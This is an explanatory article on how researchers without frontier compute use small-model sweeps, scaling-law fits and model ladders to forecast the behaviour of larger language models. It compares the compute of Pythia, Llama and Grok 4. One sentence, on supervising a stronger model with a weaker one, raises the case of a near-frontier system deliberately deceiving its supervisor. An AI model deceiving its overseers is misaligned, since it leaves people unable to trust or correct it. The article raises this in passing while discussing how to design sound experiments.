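# Multi-scale experimental designs for researchers without frontier compute

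## The compute gap and what small experiments assume

Multi-scale experimental designs use experiments on smaller or cheaper AI models to learn about the largest ones. A researcher may train one kind of model at several sizes and fit a trend, test models that others have trained and released, or build a small system that reproduces a relation thought to matter in large ones. Most people who work this way are at universities and non-profit institutes and cannot afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date). Yet many of their questions are about frontier models, such as whether a dangerous behaviour grows or fades with size.

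### How developers train a language model

Nearly all of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers used in that calculation, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Almost every current model uses the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

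Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and, after each batch, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The quantity that falls during this process is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4. This means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexities of its models and proposed that developers adopt perplexity as a common measure. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this but objected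 that perplexity covers only pretraining and that scores are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers or training data.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose, such as examples of helpful answers. They also reward the model for solving problems correctly. They call everything after pretraining "post-training". During training, they save copies of the model called checkpoints, and a researcher who has these can see when a behaviour appeared.

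Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Good settings change with model size, which makes it harder to compare sizes. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models in eight sizes for scientific use, and lowered the learning rate from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.00012 for the two largest. If they had used one rate for every size, they might have found a different trend.

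What an outsider can do with a model depends on what its developer releases. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, fine-tune it and inspect its internals, but the training data may remain secret. The developer of a fully open model, such as Pythia, also publishes the training data and code, and usually the checkpoints. Researchers can then investigate which part of the data produced a behaviour, which they can seldom determine from the weights alone. The best-known commercial models are closed, so outsiders can only send them text and read the replies.

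### The size of the gap

Researchers measure the scale of a training run in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. For a transformer a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4. The rule ignores some smaller computations. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, only the active parameters count.

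The largest Pythia model has 11,327,027,200 parameters, excluding its embedding and unembedding layers, which is the measure of size Biderman and colleagues recommend. It trained on 299,892,736,000 tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives an estimate of about 2 × 10²² FLOP for training.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 25,000 times as much as the largest Pythia model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a model as "large-scale" if its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, about five times what the largest Pythia model used.

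Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's compute at 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and its cost at $490 million, from public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Across its database, Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in either direction on its most confident entries and a thirtyfold error on speculative ones. If the Grok 4 figure were three times too high, the gap would still be a factor of about 8,000. When a developer reveals nothing useful, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

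In September 2026 Epoch's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but this may be out of date. Other parts of the summary are, since the data centre it lists as the largest has less than half the capacity of the one in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November.

Some compute figures are also now available for the closed models of 2026. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and often considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released that year, but that the biggest ones may have used more. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series, and after the disclosure he halved his estimate of the hardware Anthropic had used. Outside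 estimates of closed models can evidently be far off, and here the error made the compute gap look too wide.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the largest Pythia model | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, largest size | 2 × 10²² | 1 | the formula, with published counts |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, open-weight) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 1,900 | Epoch AI, from parameters and data size |
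| Most Claude models of 2026 | at most 10²⁶ | at most 4,900 | Anthropic, as backslashN reports |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 25,000 | Epoch AI, from xAI's statements |

These figures leave out the experiments that precede a run because, as Epoch AI notes, "training compute" normally means the final run alone. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The gap in capacity to experiment is therefore wider than the table suggests, and it tends to grow. According to Epoch's November dashboard, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year. If both trends hold, a laboratory on a flat budget would fall behind by a further factor of about three every year.

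### What academic researchers can afford

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their hardware over three weeks in April 2024. About 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more compute could keep four for weeks, or get 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several machines. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower.

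Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run existing ones or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% pretrained language models, and those had fewer than a billion parameters.

The survey recruited its fifty respondents through Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth, so they are not a random sample. It also predates much current hardware (10% of respondents had H100s), and its averages obscure large differences in access. One respondent mentioned a pool of H100s that all Swiss universities would soon share (Khandelwal and colleagues checked and put it at 10,000 chips), while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer.

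Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long training would take on such hardware. For each combination of model and GPUs, they timed a few training steps, searched for the fastest software settings and extrapolated to the full run. They projected that four A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, would train the one-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days with the fastest settings and 41 days with standard ones. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, had used 64 GPUs for three days. Dividing FLOP by the chips' advertised speed underestimated the training time with standard settings by a factor of about six, so time estimates from the formula above may be too low.

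Their timings give a rough estimate of how long an experiment at several sizes would take. On four A100s, training Pythia's 160-million, 410-million and one-billion-parameter models would take 3, 12 and 18 days, or 33 in all. A group with that hardware could therefore train its own series up to about a billion parameters in about a month. Adding the 2.8-billion model would take another 71 days, and the 6.9-billion model 170 more.

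Renting more chips would shorten the wait. Epoch AI estimates cost by dividing a model's training FLOP by the speed the chip actually achieves, then multiplying the resulting hours by the rental price. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and reaches half its peak speed, which is about what the Khandelwal timings imply for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Training the largest Pythia model would then take about 11,500 chip-hours and cost $23,000. A company could easily pay that, but it is out of reach for the 85% with no cloud budget. Frontier training would remain infeasible, since eight H100s would need about 3,500 years to supply the 246 million hours used to train Grok 4.

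Adam Gleave, founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academic computer science "is not structured to support" training on this scale. In the same article, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. But some company employees report having little more access than academics.

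### From sizes A, B and C to size D

Suppose that a group has trained its three models and found something. The inference it would like to draw runs as follows.

1. The effect appears in models of sizes A, B and C.
2. D is a far larger model.
3. So the effect appears in D.

The conclusion does not follow, and Pythia shows that the same inference can fail when an effect is absent in small models. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on questions whose terms occur often in the pretraining data. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, this correlation appeared after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through training. In smaller models it was largely missing. A group that tested only the five sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters would have reported little or no correlation, which would have been wrong for a model twice as large.

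The compute gap to the frontier is much larger than the range these small model series cover. All Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises in proportion to parameters and grows about 600-fold, or 2.8 powers of ten, from the smallest to the largest. The largest Pythia model is still 4.4 powers of ten below Grok 4 in compute. The homemade series from 160 million to one billion parameters covers one power of ten and ends five and a half below the frontier.

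D also differs from A, B and C in more than size. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity on OpenAI's own graph, although they are almost three years apart, and thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Researchers can learn little about such changes from a series of purely pretrained models. More compute also does not reliably make a model more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some observers attribute this to a lack of algorithmic improvements.

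Frontier developers also reason from small experiments to large ones. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in the same article that companies want to know they have the right algorithm before they commit compute to a long run. They then train D and learn whether they were right. Outsiders usually can't train D, so they need another premise to justify the inference.

One candidate is a stable trend. The researcher fits a line, such as outcome = a + b × log₁₀(compute), and assumes that the slope b stays the same beyond the measured range. Small errors in the slope then matter more the further the line is extended. If the fitted slope is 5 points per tenfold increase and the true one is 4, the forecast for Grok 4 from the largest Pythia model is 4.4 points too high. A worse problem is that a straight line and a curve that later flattens can fit three points equally well.

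An argument about causes does not depend on the line. If the effect has a scale-independent mechanism, a cause that operates the same way at every size, the researcher can expect the effect at D without measuring it there. This requires evidence that the proposed cause produces the effect in the small models, and a reason to think that nothing in the larger model cancels it. The clearest case would be a result that follows mathematically from the training objective, whatever the number of parameters.

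Researchers can also test the effect directly on a large open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is within a factor of about 13 of Grok 4's, so a finding that holds there needs much less extrapolation. However, the researcher can't control how the model was pretrained. Closed models make poor extra data points because outsiders often don't know their size, or even whether two of them share a pretraining run. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* had to quiz models on dated news events to guess that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward all come from the same run.

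Some experiments test claims that do not depend on absolute model size. To study whether people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves, for example, a researcher might have a small model supervise a larger one. This assumes that the outcome depends on the capability gap between supervisor and supervised, and hardly at all on how capable either one is. The assumption fails if a system near the frontier can do something to its supervisor that neither model in the small pair can do, such as deliberately deceive it.

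## Training several model sizes and fitting a trend

To find a stable trend to forecast from, researchers usually run a size sweep, in which they measure the same outcome at several model sizes and keep everything else as constant as possible. The outcome can be any numerical test result, such as the share of questions a model answers falsely. But most of what researchers know about how sweeps go wrong comes from sweeps of pretraining loss, which they can measure easily and precisely.

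### The steps of a size sweep

1. Choose sizes that lie far apart. Chance errors tilt a line through 100, 120 and 140 million parameters much more than a line through 4, 34 and 134 million.
2. Scale the training data with the model, so that every size gets about the same number of tokens per parameter. The largest Pythia model got about 26 tokens per parameter and the smallest about 600 times as many, so a difference between two Pythia sizes may come from size or from the amount of training per parameter.
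3. Tune each size separately, by training it with many combinations of hyperparameters and keeping the best, since good settings change with size.
4. Repeat runs with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the spread between seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.
5. Fit the curve to every size except the largest.
6. Predict the outcome at the largest size from the curve, and compare the prediction with the measurement.
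7. Report the trend slope with an interval. One method is to resample the runs many times, refit the curve each time and give the range that covers the middle 95% of the slopes.

The second step determines how much compute the design needs. A model twice as large that also trains on twice as many tokens needs four times the compute, so the largest sizes use nearly all the compute in a sweep. A researcher can run hundreds of experiments at the smallest sizes with the compute needed for one at the largest.

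### The scaling-law formula

For the fifth step the researcher needs a formula to fit. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most popular one for pretraining loss:

L(p, d) = e + z/p^i + n/d^k

Here L is the loss, p the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The constant e is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because a text's earlier words don't fully determine the next one. The extra loss from having too few parameters is z/p^i, where z sets its size and i sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. If i is 0.25, doubling the parameters multiplies this term by 2^−0.25, or about 0.84. The extra loss from having too little data is n/d^k, where n and k play the same roles. The researcher measures L at various values of p and d and uses the results to estimate e, z, i, n and k.

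The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget c between parameters and data. Since c = 6pd, more of one means less of the other, and the loss is lowest where i × z/p^i = k × n/d^k. From this condition it follows that

p ∝ c^(k/(i+k)),  d ∝ c^(i/(i+k)),  L − e ∝ c^(−ik/(i+k))

If i and k are equal, the best p and d both grow with the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. The two shrinking terms then combine to give L = e + A/p^i.

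This simpler formula can mislead badly, even with perfect measurements. As an invented example, suppose the true loss is 2.0 + 1.6 × (p/4M)^−0.25, and a researcher measures it at 4, 16 and 64 million parameters. The fitting program returns 1.8 + 1.8 × (p/4M)^−0.212, which has a lower irreducible loss and a slower decline.

| Parameters | p/4M | True loss | Fitted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
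| 4 million | 1 | 2.0 + 1.6 × 1 = 3.600 | 1.8 + 1.8 × 1 = 3.600 | 0.00 |
| 16 million | 4 | 2.0 + 1.6 × 0.7071 = 3.131 | 1.8 + 1.8 × 0.7454 = 3.142 | +0.01 |
| 64 million | 16 | 2.0 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 2.800 | 1.8 + 1.8 × 0.5556 = 2.800 | 0.00 |
| 256 million | 64 | 2.0 + 1.6 × 0.3536 = 2.566 | 1.8 + 1.8 × 0.4141 = 2.545 | −0.02 |
| 1,024 million | 256 | 2.0 + 1.6 × 0.25 = 2.400 | 1.8 + 1.8 × 0.3086 = 2.356 | −0.04 |
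| 16 billion | 4,000 | 2.0 + 1.6 × 0.1257 = 2.201 | 1.8 + 1.8 × 0.1723 = 2.110 | −0.09 |

The fitted and true curves differ by at most 0.01 at the three measured sizes. If two runs that differ only in their seed can differ by that much, the researcher cannot tell which curve is right. At 16 billion parameters, the fitted curve predicts a loss of 2.11, but the true loss is 2.20. Loss falls so slowly at this scale that a model on the true curve would need about 178 billion parameters, eleven times as many, to reach 2.11.

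A held-out model helps only if its size is far from the fitted sizes. At 256 million parameters the error is 0.02, which the researcher could easily attribute to chance or imperfect tuning. At a billion it is 0.04, but the held-out run takes 256 times as much compute as the largest fitted one.

### The Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreement

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published results from a range of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 7.6 times as large on only 1.3 times as many tokens. This result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5, which means that with ten times the compute, parameters and tokens should each grow 3.2-fold. They trained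 a model called Chinchilla according to this rule, and it outperformed larger models that had used similar compute.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked out why two groups had disagreed. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. For each of several compute budgets, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to these best sizes. They began with a setup close to Kaplan's and changed one thing at a time. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages. A second dataset gave nearly the same exponents.

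| Setup, each building on the one above | Exponent | 95% interval | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.82–0.85 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer included in the compute count | 0.706 | 0.69–0.72 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.59–0.62 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.56–0.59 | 10 to 39 |
| Hyperparameters tuned by size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49–0.50 | 14 to 16 |

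The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's group left it out of the compute count, which understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, because the output layer must cover the full vocabulary even in a small model.

Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate is raised gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model size, about 1.6 billion tokens. For many small models that was longer than the best training run would have been, so they needed extra tokens just to finish warmup. The group also updated the parameters only once per 524,288 tokens, so the small models trained for just a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the problem with infrequent updates and offered a corrected exponent of 0.73, still far from 0.5.

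All three choices hurt small models more than large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted line. When Porian and colleagues corrected the warmup and the tuning, the loss fell substantially at small budgets and hardly at all at large ones. Hoffmann's group had suspected a different cause, the schedule for lowering the learning rate late in training, but matching that schedule to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03.

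The usual checks on a fit would not have revealed the problem. The interval for the Kaplan-style exponent, 0.82 to 0.85, is narrow and far from 0.5. The line also fits the points slightly better than the corrected one, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.999 against 0.997. The interval measures how much the slope would vary if someone repeated the same sweep, so it does not cover a mistake that the repeat would share.

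Such a mistake also grows the further the trend is extrapolated. Chinchilla used about 23,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in the Porian experiments. If two lines with exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 agreed at that largest budget, the model sizes they predict for Chinchilla's budget would differ by a factor of 30.

### How fragile published fits are

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reviewed 51 papers on scaling to see whether the Kaplan case was unusual. Of these, 45 fitted a formula, but only 28 described how. Analysis code came with 19 papers, and the scores or checkpoints behind the fit came with 17. Most reported no meaningful check of the fitted law. Only 13 of the 51 groups had trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

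They then refitted scaling laws to three sets of data: their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the Porian runs, and 245 points that other researchers had recovered from a chart in Hoffmann's paper. They varied one decision at a time. Fitting only models of up to about 100 million parameters greatly shifted the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters. They also tried five selections of their own models, some limited by model size and some by tokens per parameter. Across these selections, the predicted best size at the compute of Llama 3 405B ranged from 1 trillion to 300 trillion parameters. With one fitting routine, the predicted best size for Chinchilla's compute budget was ten parameters.

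Lourie and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that scaling laws from models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. Li and colleagues themselves conclude more broadly that almost every reasonable choice in the process can change the result, and they know of no procedure that guarantees a good fit. This is discouraging for a group that can afford only small models, but it leaves open whether small models lack a stable law or researchers have been measuring them badly.

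### Small models need more tuning

Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University argue that the measurements are at fault. They trained Llama-style models at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each about twice the last. They fitted the formula to the four smallest sizes, from 4 million to 34 million, used the 67 million and 134 million sizes to make decisions about their method, and kept the 268 million size for the final test. They trained each model on 32 tokens per parameter.

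At each model size, they randomly sampled combinations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes between weight updates). They tried between 826 and 934 combinations at each size used for fitting, 128 at each validation size and 64 at the test size. Then they checked how much of this search the law needed.

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
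|---|---|
| 4 | no visible law |
| 16 | no law that they could estimate reliably |
| 64 | a clear law, but poor predictions for larger models |
| 256 | an accurate law |

With the full search, the predicted loss at 268 million parameters had a mean squared error of 0.00002, or a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. Measuring loss in bits per character allows comparison between tokenizers.

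Other choices mattered less. Tuning separately for each combination of size and data halved the test error, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by 98%, but a recognisable law was present without either. By contrast, a sweep with too few combinations left nothing to fit.

Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. If a researcher tries 16 combinations at each size, the chance that none of them comes that close is 0.921^16, or 27%, at the small size and 0.719^16, about 0.5%, at the large one. Small models will therefore tend to look worse than they are, so the fitted line will be too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic. The errors in Kaplan's sweep were also mainly in the small models.

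Lourie and colleagues describe the difficulty of tuning by an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss near its best value. They found that γ falls towards one as models grow. The expected gap between the best of M random runs and the true optimum shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). By their calculation, a model size with γ = 2 that needs 100 runs would need only about 14 if γ were 1, and about 860 if γ were 3. The calculation ignores random variation between seeds, and their experiments don't measure it because they fixed the seeds for all runs.

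So the sizes that need the most searching also take the least compute to search. One run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. An academic group could run the search, since trying 256 combinations at each of the four fitting sizes takes about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run, and a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU.

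Lourie and colleagues also planned how to divide a budget among model sizes, though they have not yet carried out the plan. Errors at the smallest and largest sizes distort a forecast more than errors near the middle. In their example, with four sizes that each need four times as much compute per run as the last, the largest size gets about 80% as many runs as the next largest and about three times the total compute.

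### How far the trend can stretch

The 268-million-parameter test model is eight times the size of the largest fitted one and used 64 times the compute. Its training run took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Grok 4 took more than ten million times as much. Lourie and colleagues also drew several independent samples, each with 128 runs per model size from 4 to 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to each sample. As in the invented example, the laws agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely from sample to sample.

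Their formula for how errors spread can quantify this in a simpler case, where the researcher already knows the irreducible loss and fits a straight line to the logarithms of size and excess loss. In one example, the researcher trains models at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, each double the last, and forecasts the excess loss at 17 billion. Measuring the excess loss 1% too high at the smallest size makes the forecast 2.9% too low, while the same error at the largest size makes it 3.4% too high. In practice the researcher also has to estimate the irreducible loss, which makes the forecast more uncertain.

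They conclude that researchers should compare models near the data and be wary of long extrapolations. This is sensible, but it gives up much of what a researcher without frontier compute wanted from the sweep, which was a prediction for a model too large to train.

### A test on a settled question

To show what small sweeps can still do, Lourie and colleagues used theirs to study where to place a transformer's normalization layers, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers that pass through the model and keep training stable. The original transformer had them after each processing step (post-norm), but developers now usually place them before it (pre-norm).

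They trained pre-norm models with 128 combinations of settings at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm models were harder to tune, so for those they tried 511 combinations at 4 million, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. By their compute ratios, the whole experiment uses about as much compute as 4.6 runs at a billion parameters. With the extra training that their learning-rate schedule requires, the total is roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about as much as for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. By the Khandelwal projection, that would take 18 days on four A100s, although many small runs may use the chips less efficiently.

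Before comparing pre-norm and post-norm, they checked the method's assumptions. The best runs' scores were distributed as they expected near an optimum, though for post-norm this held only among the very best runs. Tuning became much easier with size for pre-norm but only slightly easier for post-norm. Pre-norm and post-norm models with equal loss got similar scores on several standard question sets. The fitted law predicted results at the held-out 134-million size very well for pre-norm and tolerably for post-norm.

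Pre-norm scaled better across the sizes they trained, but the extrapolation to larger sizes depended on what they assumed about irreducible loss. The curves crossed and post-norm eventually came out ahead when each design had its own irreducible loss, whereas pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared one. They favoured pre-norm because it was easier to tune throughout and did better at the sizes they trained.

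Sharing one irreducible loss across architectures is reasonable if that loss reflects the unpredictability of text, since moving a layer should not change how predictable text is. But Li and colleagues report that a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues found the opposite, that improvements in architecture shifted only the irreducible loss. Fits to the models of 4 to 134 million parameters could not settle the question, because the laws with shared and separate irreducible losses predicted the held-out size about equally well.

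Lourie and colleagues also knew the accepted answer when they weighed the evidence. A group working on an open question would have had two conflicting extrapolations and a preference for the design that was easier to tune. That evidence is useful but weaker than the phrase "recover the answer" suggests. The method would be more convincing if someone used it to correctly predict the winner of a dispute before large training runs settled it.

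### What the two sides still dispute

The clearest disagreement is over tuning. Li and colleagues found that searching for the best learning rate at each size gave a less stable fit than using one fixed rate, and they recommend either a fixed rate or a simple formula that adjusts it by size. Lourie and colleagues recommend searching hundreds of hyperparameter combinations. The two findings may be compatible. Li's group tried learning rates that differed by factors of 2 to 2.5, and suspected that the best rate fell between them, so each model missed its optimum by a different amount. A coarse search would then add noise, and Lourie's group also saw noise with 4 and 16 combinations. A group without the compute for a thorough search may well do better with a formula.

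Porian and colleagues searched hyperparameters thoroughly on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted formulas for the best batch size and learning rate, and used these for the larger models. The search took about as much compute as a scaling-law experiment. Other researchers have proposed rules for carrying tuned settings up to larger models, and Lourie and colleagues expect many of these to work, since large models are less sensitive to these settings.

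The three groups also judge a scaling law by different standards. Lourie and colleagues ask how well it predicts the loss of a larger model, while Li's and Porian's groups mainly ask how well it predicts the best split between parameters and data. The split is harder to predict because a model somewhat larger or smaller than the best size reaches nearly the same loss. A law can therefore predict loss to within a few thousandths and still be far off on the split. This probably explains why Lourie's group found little difference among six ways of counting parameters, while a change in how Porian's group counted them moved the exponent from 0.84 to 0.71.

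Lourie's results show that tiny, well-tuned models can predict the loss of a model eight times the size of the largest one fitted, but they do not refute Li's results. It is still unknown whether equally thorough tuning would also stabilize the predicted splits that varied so widely in Li's refits, but a university group would have the resources to find out.

Li and colleagues warn against mixing results from different datasets in one fit, and Lourie and colleagues likewise restrict their whole method to changes in the model, with the pretraining data held fixed. Their reason is that low loss matters only as a sign of ability, and models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they trained on the same data. Even then, predicting a particular task score from the loss is a separate problem. A researcher testing whether removing a topic from the training data makes a model safer is changing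 the data, so loss can't stand in for the outcome, and the researcher has to measure the behaviour itself at every size.

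## Predicting task performance from smaller models

Most questions about frontier models concern what they can do, which researchers usually measure with tests such as sets of multiple-choice questions. Researchers call these tests downstream tasks. A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's score on such a task at a larger scale. These formulas fail far more often than scaling laws for loss, partly because of how tests turn a model's probabilities into a score.

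### From loss to score

In one common format, the tester calculates the model's loss on each answer option and takes the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. As models grow, the loss on the correct answer usually falls gradually. But the model gains a point only when the correct option overtakes the best wrong one, so every question has its own threshold. Over many questions the score follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a formula equivalent to this one:

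accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, the model's loss on the correct answers. The constant b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness of the curve. For example, suppose a test has four options per question, so b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, and let L₀ = 1 and k = 8.

| Task loss | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
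|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.6% | 27.9% | 37.6% | 62.5% | 87.4% | 97.1% |

The loss falls by 0.2 at every step, but the gain in accuracy ranges from 2 points to 25. A researcher whose models reach losses of 1.6 and 1.4 can hardly tell them apart by accuracy, since a guessing model's score on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2 points. The researcher also could not predict the later rise in accuracy from those scores. For a researcher whose models all have losses below 0.6, the test has almost no room left to show improvement.

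Scores also fluctuate during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a 1.7-point range within the last 30 checkpoints. When they used smaller models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks, the forecasts tended to be worse on tasks where the large model's score fluctuated more (a correlation of 0.65). This fluctuation limits how accurate any forecast can reliably be, but it accounts for less than half of the variance in forecast error across tasks.

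### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

Before his work on tuning small models, Nicholas Lourie had studied how often downstream scaling laws hold at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed results that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. Gadre's group had pretrained models of different sizes on several large text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie's group counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed

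score = a × e^(c × L) + b

where L is now the model's loss on held-out text. This held for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, the scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or shot up in a steep sigmoid.

The 39% is not a base rate for the next test a researcher might pick, because the 46 tasks come from one project and the paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit. The paper also counts clean sigmoids as failures on the grounds that they are hard to extrapolate, whereas Bhagia's group fit sigmoids on purpose.

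More worryingly, the trends changed easily when the setting did. Training losses on different text aren't directly comparable, so comparing models trained on different text requires measuring their loss on the same data. Lourie's group tried measuring it on web text from a collection named C4 and on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a description, models trained on C4 and on a rival collection, RedPajama, fell on one curve when loss was measured on web text. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models seemed much better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models came out ahead with web text and the C4 models came out ahead with code.

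Lourie's group also compared ten tasks that appear both in Gadre's results and in a 2025 study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. They measured the loss of 200 of Magnusson's checkpoints, from models of 20 million to one billion parameters, on the same web text. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean law in Magnusson's. Gadre's version of the test offered a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a yes/no question set, showed no trend in Magnusson's results because the models' losses were too close together, but showed one over Gadre's wider range. At least some of Gadre's runs used testing software with a faulty answer key for one of the ten tasks, so Lourie's group left that task out of their analysis.

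A researcher can guard against some errors in predicting task performance from smaller models by covering a wide range of losses, plotting the points before fitting anything, and keeping the test format identical at every model size. A trend found in one setup may still be absent in another, and a single sweep can't rule that out.

### Ladders of small models

Gadre's group found single tasks too hard to predict accurately, so they forecast the average error over many tasks, with experiments that used at least 5% of the compute of the models they forecast. An average is less noisy, but it is of little use to a researcher who cares about one ability. Bhagia and colleagues forecast performance on individual tasks for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a fully open series from the Allen Institute for AI.

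1. They trained 16 "ladder" models with the targets' architecture and data mixture. These came in four sizes (190, 370 and 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), and each size got 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter.
2. They fitted the usual scaling-law formula to the results, with task loss in place of pretraining loss.
3. They fitted the sigmoid from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints from the same runs.
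4. They calculated each target's task loss from its size and data, and then its accuracy from that loss.

The forecasts were within 2 points of the true accuracy on four tasks, including HellaSwag and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Across all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. Fitting accuracy directly to model size and training data, without using the task loss, gave an average error of more than 30 points.

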